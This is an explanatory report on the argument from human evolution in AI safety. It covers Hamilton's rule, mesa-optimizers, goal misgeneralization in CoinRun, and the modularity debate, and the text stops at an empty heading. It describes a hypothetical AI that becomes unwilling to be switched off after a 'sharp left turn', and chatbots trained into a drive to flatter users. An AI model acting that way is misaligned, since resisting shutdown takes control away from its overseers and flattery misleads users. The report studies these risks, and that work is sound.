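# What the evolution of human intelligence shows about how capabilities and values generalize

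## The argument from human evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from human evolution is a line of reasoning in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It starts from two things people did in the 1960s. They flew to the Moon using brains that evolved long before rockets existed, so abilities that served hunter-gatherers also worked for spaceflight. They also began to take the contraceptive pill, which let them have sex without having children. The desires that served hunter-gatherers still motivate people in much the same way, but no longer lead them to spread their genes as far as they could.

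Some AI researchers see a precedent here. Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through a training process that repeatedly adjusts the system toward better scores, rather than writing the behaviour line by line. If training works on an AI somewhat as natural selection worked on humans, the skills it produces might carry over to situations that never came up in training, while the values that developers hoped to instil might not. The version of this argument that people now mostly discuss comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares expects some AI eventually to master fields like physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humanity reached the Moon without "many generations of killing off the least-successful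 rocket engineers". Soares predicts that the system's alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its makers intended) will turn out to be shallow at the same moment that it masters these fields.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains for one thing only, success in passing on genes.
2. The abilities that came out of this process work far beyond the environment in which humans evolved.
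3. Human motives did not come to track success in passing on genes, even after people understood that this was what selection had favoured.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection: in both, a search process keeps whatever performs well, and nobody writes the goal into the result.
5. So an AI's capabilities may go on working in new situations where its intended values do not.

This list contains three claims, about human ability, human motives and AI, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

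*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* states the capability claim in its simplest form, which is that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) although natural selection never put pressure on them to solve problems in either. People clearly do these things, but the explanation is open to dispute. If their success depends mostly on knowledge that societies accumulated over thousands of years, achievements like the moon landing are weaker evidence of how well a single brain, or a single trained system, will handle unfamiliar problems.

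The argument also needs the claim that human motives became less reliable at producing reproductive success once people had new options, and that learning about evolution did not reverse this. Showing that humans don't aim to spread their genes is not enough, because squirrels don't either. A squirrel buries nuts because it has an urge to, and that works as long as buried nuts get squirrels through the winter. There is also room to doubt how much the link between human motives and reproductive success has weakened. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell replies that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's own measure.

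The argument also depends on the human case applying to AI. Soares treats this as a separate question in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He calls it "hopefully uncontroversial" that people regularly trade reproductive success off against other things they value. He considers it more debatable that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include reproductive success. A reader can accept the claim about humans and still think that AI training is too unlike natural selection for the comparison to hold. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that the human leap came about because each generation's learning no longer died with it, and Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, considers evolution "not a great analogy" for AI development. The conclusion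 about AI could also be true even if the human case were no evidence for it, since an AI might learn the wrong goal for reasons that have no parallel in biology.

### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, the variants that leave more offspring become common. The process has no foresight. When people write that selection "wanted" something, they mean only that selection consistently favoured it.

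Biologists use the word fitness for an organism's expected number of offspring. "Expected" is there because luck plays a part: lightning may kill a strong and fertile animal, and its genes are no worse for that. But having offspring is not the only way for an organism to get copies of its genes into the next generation. The sterile workers of an ant colony have no offspring, and they spend their whole lives helping the queen to produce more of theirs. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for such helpfulness will spread. His condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

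rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the one who receives the help, both counted in offspring. The remaining term, r, is their relatedness: the probability that the two carry copies of the same gene from a shared ancestor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives its value as 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins.

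Suppose a gene makes animals share food with a sibling in hard times, and that sharing leaves the giver with one fewer expected offspring and the sibling with three more. Then rB is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the giver loses, so the gene spreads. If the animals shared with cousins on the same terms, rB would be 1/8 × 3, or 0.375, and the gene would die out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the gene to spread.

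Inclusive fitness extends this accounting to a whole organism. It consists of the organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, stresses that Hamilton's definition counts only effects the organism itself causes. A childless woman, for example, gains inclusive fitness from her nieces only to the extent that she affected how many of them there are or how many children they go on to have. Counting someone's children is therefore not enough to measure their inclusive fitness. Writers on AI usually mean inclusive genetic fitness when they write "fitness", and this report does the same.

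Hamilton's rule can hold without any animal knowing who its relatives are. Many birds feed whatever chicks they find in their nest. In most nests those chicks are their own, so the habit raises fitness, but cuckoos exploit it by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. The AI literature calls "a chick in my nest" a proxy, meaning something that went along with fitness in past conditions and that the animal now pursues for its own sake. A drive is an innate source of motivation, such as hunger or the urge to feed chicks. The host birds' drive misfires even though they lack the remarkable ability to generalize that took humans to the moon. This is a reason to keep the claims about capabilities and values separate.

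### Training and the system it produces

The search process behind most current AI is gradient descent. A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and together these determine what output follows from a given input. Developers choose a measure of error, the loss. The training algorithm works out, for every number in the network, whether nudging it up or down would lower the loss, moves them all a small step in the better direction, and then does the same again with new examples. In symbols, each step replaces the numbers θ with

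θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to each number, and η the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, where the system takes actions and receives a reward, the adjustments go toward higher reward instead.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the terms used to compare machine learning with evolution. They distinguish what a system is good for from what, if anything, it is trying to do. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't trying to do anything; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Most trained networks may be like bottle caps. But a network could learn to search through possible plans and pick those that score well by its own standard. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer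 and the network the mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is from a Greek word for "below"). Plainer, slightly looser terms are "outer process", for the search that shapes a system, and "inner learner", for the learning and goal-pursuing system that results. With humans, natural selection is the outer process and a person's brain is the inner learner.

The trouble is that the outer process has no direct grip on the inner learner's goal. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a pair of equations:

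θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the behaviour of a system with numbers θ, O_base is the standard used in training, and O_mesa is the standard the system itself uses. In the left-hand equation, training selects the numbers whose behaviour scores best on O_base. O_mesa appears only in the right-hand equation, where the system chooses its behaviour. Two systems with different goals but identical behaviour in training therefore get the same score, and training does not favour either one.

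Hubinger and colleagues call a mismatch between the training standard and the system's own goal a failure of inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the training standard captures what the programmers wanted. "Misalignment" covers failures of both kinds. It is a difference between what a system pursues and what the process that shaped it selected for, or what the people who shaped it intended. The human case can illustrate only the inner failure, because natural selection had no intentions that fitness might have failed to capture.

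### When conditions change

A wrong goal can stay hidden as long as conditions stay the same. It shows up under distribution shift, a change between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it now acts. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching a door and learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce the same behaviour in those mazes, but they lead the agent to different objects in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

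Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in a real, if small, system. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else is worth any. During training it always lay at the far right end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. It had apparently learned to go right. (Not quite to the exclusion of everything else: it missed the coin less often than an agent would that could not see coins at all.)

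An agent that fell into the first pit would have shown a failure of capability generalization, meaning that its skills had stopped working in situations unlike those that shaped them. The CoinRun agent showed a failure of value generalization, because its skills worked but its motives no longer produced the intended result. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and consider it potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. They took the term from Shah and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it for any kind of machine learning.

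The CoinRun experiment shows, without evidence from biology, that training can produce lasting skills together with the wrong goal, so the human case doesn't have to support that claim alone. The experiment doesn't show that this will happen in systems as capable as the ones Soares has in mind. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels also greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, though someone had to know that the coin's position was the problem.

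### From essays on evolution to a book about AI

The argument took its present shape over nearly two decades, and its proponents grew more confident in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote an early form of it in essays from 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides for the idea that organisms carry out the behaviours that worked for their ancestors and do not calculate what would work now. Taste buds that once led people to scarce calories now lead them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses contraception and adds that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness, and that people who learn of it feel no urge to adopt it as their purpose. Neither essay is about AI, and Yudkowsky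 was glad of the outcome, because the drives that selection left behind include love, curiosity and a taste for music. Later writings put AI developers in the position of natural selection, and from that position the same outcome looks worse.

Hubinger and colleagues brought evolution into a technical discussion of machine learning in 2019. People can do things that are wholly new in evolutionary terms, such as build computers, but because they pursue their own objectives, they can do very badly by evolution's objective, for instance by deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen, but they warn in a footnote that they do not expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny". Langosco and colleagues also spend only a few sentences on it, noting that humans care more about food or love than about the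 number of their descendants.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, made human evolution a central piece of evidence. It treats evolution as the one known case in which an outer process produced a general intelligence. Selection, Yudkowsky writes, worked on "a very exact, very simple loss function" and still did not produce creatures that pursue it. (Birch's account of inclusive fitness suggests that the target was less simple and exact, because inclusive fitness is well defined only if each organism's reproductive success divides neatly into parts owed to particular individuals, which is at best approximately true in real populations.) In Yudkowsky's account, the link between human motives and fitness survived farming and broke much later, during a burst of new technology, including contraception, that was very brief by the standards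 of natural selection. Yudkowsky infers that an AI might look well-behaved through most of its development and then go wrong in many ways at about the same time.

In a post the same year, Soares called this turning point the sharp left turn, when an AI's capabilities start to work far outside training but its alignment does not. He notes that the AI need not redesign itself to reach this point, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. He imagines a company that trains its systems to follow instructions in plain English, to let operators switch them off and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything goes well until the turn, when the systems become more capable and are no longer willing to be switched off. Soares therefore takes little comfort in good behaviour before the turn. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels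 do, but he sees no reason to think a chimpanzee with an enhanced mind would be any readier to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of fitness.

Soares argues that skills generalize further than goals because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Minds therefore tend to converge on competence, while nothing comparable pulls their goals toward the ones their makers prefer. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, reality "hits back" at a false belief, because predictions fail and training corrects the error, but not at a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere.

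Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* list the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions covered. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay in the same online material, leaves out the moon landing and is almost entirely about motives. Its main examples are squirrels and their nuts, and humans and their taste for sweets. Selection could more easily attach pleasure to the taste of sugar than build in a concept of nutrition, and that pleasure stopped tracking nutrition when people grew clever enough to make junk food. Soares gave much the same account on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he stressed that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became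 a large one after a "technological upgrade".

The essay's AI counterpart to the sweet tooth is flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering their users, and they seem to have developed something like a basic drive to flatter, which does damage when a user is at risk of psychosis. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say it was helpful" fit the training data equally well, much as "reach a door" and "reach something red" did in the maze. The essay does not claim that future systems will repeat the squirrel's history in detail, but it argues that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to lead to trouble, including methods with no parallel in biology. It compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because they can select for the behaviour they want but do not know what inside the system produces it.

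## How natural selection gave brains drives rather than the goal of spreading genes

Natural selection gave animals hunger, pain, lust and parental love rather than a desire to spread their genes. In principle it could have produced animals that wanted to spread their genes and worked out how, because it acts on what animals do and only indirectly on why they do it. It didn't, partly because an animal can find out little about its own fitness and partly because there are limits to what a genome can build.

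### Why a desire for fitness did not evolve

An animal can only want things that its brain can detect or represent. Ancestral animals had no concept of a gene, so no mutation could make them want to spread their genes. They could detect an empty stomach, a burn, a receptive mate or a crying infant. A mutation that made one of these slightly more pleasant or unpleasant changed behaviour straight away, and selection could keep or discard that mutation. Hunger and pain are also far older than any brain capable of abstract thought. By the time human ancestors could have understood what fitness was, they already had drives that promoted it reasonably well.

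An animal that had the goal of spreading its genes would still need to learn which acts served it, and the feedback is poor. The results of choosing a mate appear months or years later, in the number and health of the young, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. Mating with a close relative harms later generations, and the parents have no way to trace that harm to its cause. Luck also makes it hard to tell which acts helped, since a careful mother can lose her whole litter to a flood.

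A system can still learn when feedback comes late. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program whose reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero learned superhuman strategy from that signal, but it could play the game over and over. An animal has one life, and by the time the result is known, it is usually too late to try anything else.

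Natural selection draws on far more data than any one animal can learn from. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the signal is the number of offspring, and the data come from quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Across that many lives, even a small and delayed effect changes which genes become common. The harm from inbreeding appears too slowly for any one animal to learn about it, but selection can still produce an aversion to mating with siblings.

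It also helps an animal to be born already knowing what to do. Zador imagines one species whose young perform at 98 percent of adult level at birth, and a competitor whose young start at 50 percent and need a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species wins, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is useful when conditions change too quickly for genetic change to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Even quite elaborate behaviour can be innate. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species still dig the burrows typical of their own species.

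### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. There are four kinds, so each carries at most 2 bits of information and the whole genome at most 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Zador compares this with the wiring of the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons and some 10¹⁴ connections between them. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

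10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if every letter of it specified wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and find that the genome falls short by a factor of 100,000 to a million. (The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has more than enough room to list every connection between its 302 neurons.) The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram.

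Instincts can still be sophisticated. Shuvaev and colleagues took an artificial network with about 600,000 connections that recognises handwritten digits, and trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to reproduce each connection from labels on the two neurons it joined. When the genome was 322 times smaller than the original network, the network it produced identified 94 percent of digits correctly before any training of its own, against about 98 percent for a fully trained network. When the genome was 1,038 times smaller, the figure was 79 percent. The inherited skill was narrow, and it gave no head start on pictures of clothing, which the network learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from random connections. But when the genome encoded a network trained on a harder set of colour photographs, part of what it encoded helped a new network learn to read house numbers.

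A small genome can encode a lot of ready-made behaviour, but it has much more trouble encoding abstract goals. A person's concept of a grandchild, or of a gene, is a pattern of connections that forms after birth and differs between brains, so no stretch of DNA can refer to it. A short instruction can sometimes accomplish a lot. One of Zador's examples is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. Go has a score, but a brain told to "have as many descendants as possible" would need some way of counting them. Genome size is not a fixed limit either, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human one. The figures are best read as showing that detailed wiring takes a lot of genetic information to specify, which favours drives that need little such wiring.

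Hunger shows how little computation a drive can require. An animal's energy reserves are a rough record of its recent luck in finding food, so a thin animal has probably been foraging in a poor area. *Trust your gut* (2018) compares animals that act on their bodily state with ideal Bayesian learners, which correctly update their estimate of local conditions after each new piece of evidence. It finds that acting on bodily state is almost as effective. Because this requires no calculation, it can easily be the better mechanism for an animal that would otherwise have to grow and feed a larger brain, even if it is slightly less accurate.

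### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (2015) conclude in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers." An adaptation is a trait that exists because of what it did for the ancestors who had it. In behaviour, they argue, selection acts on the link between information and action. Running helps an animal if it is running away from a lion but not if it is running toward one, so selection keeps brain circuits that connect the sight of a stalking lion to flight. Such a circuit exists because it helped past animals survive and reproduce, and it guides what an animal does now whether or not that still helps the animal reproduce.

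An animal with drives and an animal with the goal of spreading its genes would behave differently only where satisfying a drive and leaving descendants require different actions. Tooby and Cosmides point out that many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. A man trying to maximise his offspring would do the reverse. Sperm banks are recent, but that explains the behaviour only if men are acting on evolved drives, because a man pursuing the goal itself would notice the new opportunity.

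Tooby and Cosmides also claim that nobody could build, even in principle, a device that works out in every situation what would maximise its fitness. The explanation of drives requires only the weaker claim that, where ancestral animals lived, such a device would have been slower, made more errors or used more resources than a collection of drives.

Biologists nevertheless had good reasons to model animals as fitness maximisers. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour fits an animal's surroundings, work out the best strategy and then check whether the animal follows it. Alan Grafen called the assumption behind this method the "phenotypic gambit". *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* (2012) describes it as treating the genetic details of a trait as largely irrelevant to the model. Behavioural ecologists usually treat the psychological details the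 same way.

The gambit has often worked. In 1967 Hamilton, of Hamilton's rule, considered insects such as parasitic wasps that mate where they hatch. If one female lays all the eggs at a site, her sons will compete only with each other, for their own sisters, so she does best with mostly daughters and just a few sons. If several females share the site, the best proportion of sons is higher. Wasps adjust their broods in roughly this way, presumably without knowing why. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) defends this kind of model by arguing that the complaint that animals could not do the calculations is a fair objection to a theory of what controls their behaviour from moment to moment, but not to a prediction of what mechanisms built by selection will lead them to do.

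Sometimes the mechanism makes a difference to the prediction. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024) gives the example of an animal choosing between option A, which pays off 70 percent of the time, and option B, which pays off 30 percent of the time. Always choosing A would bring a reward on 70 percent of tries. Most animals choose A only about 70 percent of the time, a habit called probability matching, and so they succeed on

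0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 percent of tries. One possible explanation is that matching is a by-product of a learning mechanism that selection favoured for its overall performance. The success of maximiser models is thus compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's view. One would expect such models to work best in conditions like those that shaped the animal, because there, executing an adaptation and maximising fitness mostly lead to the same acts.

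### How drives become learned values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who doubts the evolution analogy, has developed a detailed account of how a brain that starts with innate drives acquires, within one lifetime, wishes that no newborn has, such as getting out of debt. He divides the brain into two closely connected parts. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and several other large structures. Its output early in life is more or less random. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come largely from the genome, and they run reflexes and supply the signals of pleasure and discomfort that train the learning subsystem.

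Suppose someone bites into an excellent cake for the first time. The taste signal goes both to the cortex and to the brainstem, where innate circuits respond strongly. The learning subsystem had predicted a milder response, and the difference corrects its later predictions. From then on, when the person thinks about eating that cake, the subsystem predicts something good, which makes the thought attractive. A workable plan for getting the cake is more attractive than an idle thought about it, and carrying out the plan is more attractive still. Genes contain nothing about bakeries or telephones, but this process leads the person to telephone a bakery.

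On this account, the genome cannot connect a drive directly to the concept of cake, because experience determines which neurons represent that concept. The genome can supply only innate responses, and the brain learns which of its concepts predict them. This would also explain why learning about natural selection doesn't give people a new drive. A biology student acquires the concept of fitness, but it becomes attractive only if it comes to predict something the steering circuits already respond to, such as other people's approval.

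The innate responses have to come from trial and error over generations. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991 with artificial creatures in a simple world of food, obstacles and carnivores. The creatures' genes fixed one network that rated situations as good or bad. A second network controlled their actions, and learning adjusted it toward whatever the first rated highly. These ratings were the only rewards. In the early generations they were mostly wrong, and learning made the creatures better at fatal things like approaching carnivores. Selection took many generations to make the ratings accurate enough about food and danger for learning to be useful.

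Much of Byrnes's account is conjecture, presented as Byrnes's current belief rather than as the consensus of neuroscientists. The planning step is the least settled part. An earlier version tied the appeal of a plan more closely to how strongly it activates the idea of eating the cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake probably activates that idea more strongly than looking up the way to a cash machine, even though the latter is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage and now leaves open how the brain tells a plan from a fantasy. No one knows exactly which innate circuits lie behind many ordinary motives either, such as Byrnes's example of wanting to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

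Chen and Macosko offer some anatomical support for the two-part division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of nerve cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex mostly repeats the same types. This is what one would expect if the deep regions contained many special-purpose circuits and the cortex ran a general learning method on a large scale. Researchers have also produced thirst, itch and nausea in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells in the deep regions. The cell data are independent of Byrnes, but Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their interpretation and helping with the writing.

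Other researchers think the learning parts of the brain contain more innate content. Zador notes that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, and suggests that inherited circuitry provides a scaffold for learning particular faces. (Byrnes would explain an early interest in faces by circuits in the brainstem.) Tooby and Cosmides go much further, arguing that evolution equipped the mind with perhaps thousands of concepts, including "kin" and "cheater". These researchers disagree about how people come to want particular things, but none of them proposes an innate concept of fitness, and none of their accounts would give people a drive to spread genes.

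### When the cue and fitness come apart

Drives that rely on a local cue can misfire in insects as well as in birds that feed cuckoo chicks. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz watched male jewel beetles flying around Dongara, Western Australia, in search of the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* recounts that two of the males landed on a beer bottle and tried to mate with it. Gwynne and Rentz found two more males nearby doing the same with other bottles.

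The species is a glossy golden brown, and the bottles were apparently brown, shiny and bumpy enough to pass for a female. Before people began leaving bottles in the scrub, approaching large objects that looked like this was presumably a good way to find a mate. Biologists call a stimulus supernormal when it triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does, and jewel beetles on beer bottles are a standard example. They use the broader term evolutionary trap when a change in the environment makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals into harmful choices. We can't tell from four males on bottles how much the trap harmed the population, but these males could still fly, search and land normally while their mating drive was directed at the wrong object.

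A trap can arise without a tempting new object. Chen and Macosko describe caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat time their growth by temperature. Migration and plant growth used to coincide. They no longer do as the climate warms, but the caribou still migrate according to day length. This is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that raised fitness in past environments no longer does so.

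People have made sweetness a misleading cue. Ice cream still delivers the energy that a sweet taste used to signal, but sweeteners such as saccharin and sucralose stimulate the sweet receptors on the tongue while supplying practically no calories. In Byrnes's terms, the brainstem circuits respond to the taste, and knowing what is in a drink does not switch them off. People can enjoy a drink just as much after reading on the label that it contains no energy, and many buy it for that reason.

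Diet drinks do not necessarily reduce fitness. Where food is plentiful, avoiding sugar may improve a person's health a little, and the effect on the number of surviving children is probably too small to measure. Sweeteners are better evidence that people want the taste than that wanting it reduces their fitness. People usually choose a diet drink over a sugary one because of other desires, such as wanting to be healthy or attractive, which also come from drives that natural selection produced.

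## Whether human ability comes from a general intelligence or from specialised mechanisms

Human abilities evolved in the same conditions as human drives, yet they still worked when people began to build rockets. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought selection could not explain abilities that extend so far beyond what early humans needed. Selection favours only what is useful at the time, and in Wallace's view a brain slightly better than a gorilla's would have been enough for hunting and gathering, yet foragers have brains nearly as good as a philosopher's. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution. Few scientists now accept that conclusion, but the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that the puzzle is serious.

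Part of the answer is that Wallace underrated how much intelligence foraging takes. Pinker quotes an account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in deep burrows with several exits. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They fan smoke into it, watch where the smoke comes out, and seal those exits. Once, after digging had failed several times, a hunter pushed a knotted vine down the hole and twirled it while the others listened for the knot with their ears to the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

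People who hunt armadillos already reason about hidden causes, distances and the habits of an animal they can't see. But hunting doesn't require calculus, and psychologists disagree about what explains people's ability to do things like that. Some credit a general ability that works on almost any subject, while others credit a large collection of modules, mental mechanisms that each evolved for one kind of problem.

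### The case for modules

A reasoner with no built-in assumptions has too many possibilities to consider. If ten actions are possible at each of six steps, there are a million possible plans. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) argue in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* that natural selection avoided this "combinatorial explosion" by adding specialised mechanisms. Ancestral problems fell into types, such as avoiding predators, finding food and choosing mates, and a mechanism for one type can take shortcuts that would be useless or harmful for others. They accept that the mind also has a few general-purpose tools.

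Cosmides and colleagues also cited computers as evidence. They argued that if general rules of logic were enough for intelligence, machines running them at great speed should have become intelligent, but had not. This argument has since become much weaker. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, point out that general learning methods with more computing power overtook programs with built-in expert knowledge in speech recognition, chess and computer vision.

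A mind doesn't have to consist entirely of specialised modules to avoid combinatorial explosion. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, describe less restrictive ways of guiding learning. Animals readily link a taste but not a sound to later nausea, and the young of many species attend to whatever their elders are handling. Such biases reduce the number of possibilities a general learner has to consider, but they don't determine what it concludes.

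Part of the dispute is about what "module" means. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the word for a mechanism that is fast, automatic and cut off from information in the rest of the mind. An optical illusion, for example, persists even after the viewer knows it is an illusion. Psychologists widely accept that perception has such modules. Tooby and Cosmides, Pinker and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber extend the idea to reasoning, where supporters often define modules more loosely. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who also supports this view, thinks most modules are specialised learning systems. Burkart and colleagues observe that a mind made of such systems could also have general intelligence.

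Mental modules that evolved for foraging could still contribute to spaceflight. Sperber distinguishes the inputs a module evolved to handle from all the inputs that trigger it. A module for recognising faces, for example, also responds to masks and portraits. Pinker adds that people can combine faculties that evolved for physical and social problems in new ways and apply them to abstract subjects, much as they do when they use metaphors. Engineers, for instance, picture a planet's gravity as a well that a rocket has to climb out of. If people learn new subjects this way, their abilities should transfer well to new problems that resemble old ones, and badly where the resemblance is misleading.

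In June 1965, Gemini 4 astronaut James McDivitt tried to reach his capsule's spent rocket stage by pointing the capsule at it and firing the thrusters, which is roughly how one catches anything on Earth. The gap widened, because forward thrust lifts a spacecraft into a higher orbit, which takes longer to complete. Astronauts had to learn that catching up can mean slowing down first, and by December two Gemini capsules had met in orbit. One would expect this mistake from a mind made of specialised modules, but a general learner that had spent its whole life on the ground would probably have made it too.

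### The card task

The best-known evidence for a reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must name the cards that need turning over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, while 46 percent chose A and 4 and 33 percent chose A alone.

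Scores rise sharply when the rule describes an exchange, such as "If you drive my car, you have to fill up afterwards." The cards now stand for people, and the ones to check are the person who drove and the person who didn't fill up. This has the same logical form as choosing A and 7. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, put the usual success rate for such rules at 65 to 80 percent, against about 10 percent for the standard version. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to a module for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. They argue that exchange between unrelated individuals could not have evolved unless cooperators could spot cheaters and stop helping them.

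Critics have proposed less specialised causes. People might be good at reasoning about any rule on what is permitted, or at noticing violations that leave someone worse off. Cosmides and colleagues tested these ideas by changing small details of the story, such as whether the violator stood to gain and whether the violation was an accident. An accidental violation harms the other party just as much as a deliberate one, so if people were noticing harm, they would look for both. Instead, they looked for violations only when this was likely to expose someone who meant to cheat, and permission rules in general did not prompt them to look.

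Sperber believes in modules but doubts that this task reveals one. He, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people pick whichever cards the story makes seem relevant, and that a story about cheating makes the rule-breaking combination relevant. They wrote stories that involved no exchange but made that combination matter for other reasons, and many more people than usual chose the correct cards.

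Van Lier and colleagues asked whether detecting cheaters takes mental effort. In their main experiment, 281 students solved one version of the puzzle, some of them while holding a pattern of four dots in memory. The extra load lowered scores on the non-social version but did not change scores on the exchange version. In a smaller experiment, scores on a short test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong correlated with success on the non-social version (r = 0.38) but not reliably with success on the exchange version (r = 0.16). However, with about 55 people in each group, the two correlations are not clearly different.

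A skill can be effortless without being innate. Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which evolved, from secondary modules, which are skills that someone learned with effort and practised until they became automatic, such as solving familiar kinds of equation. Both are fast and undemanding. Good performance among the Shiwiar of Ecuador and in children as young as four makes it unlikely that cheater detection comes from Western schooling, but every known society practises exchange, so children everywhere have a chance to learn about it. Content also affects reasoning in systems that have no evolved modules at all, as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports. (Language models do learn from human writing, so they may have picked up a human habit.)

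The low scores on Wason's original puzzle matter as much as the high scores on the social version. If people had a built-in faculty of logic that worked equally well on any subject, far more than five of the 128 students should have chosen the right cards. So if general intelligence exists, it must be something other than built-in logic.

### A common factor in test scores

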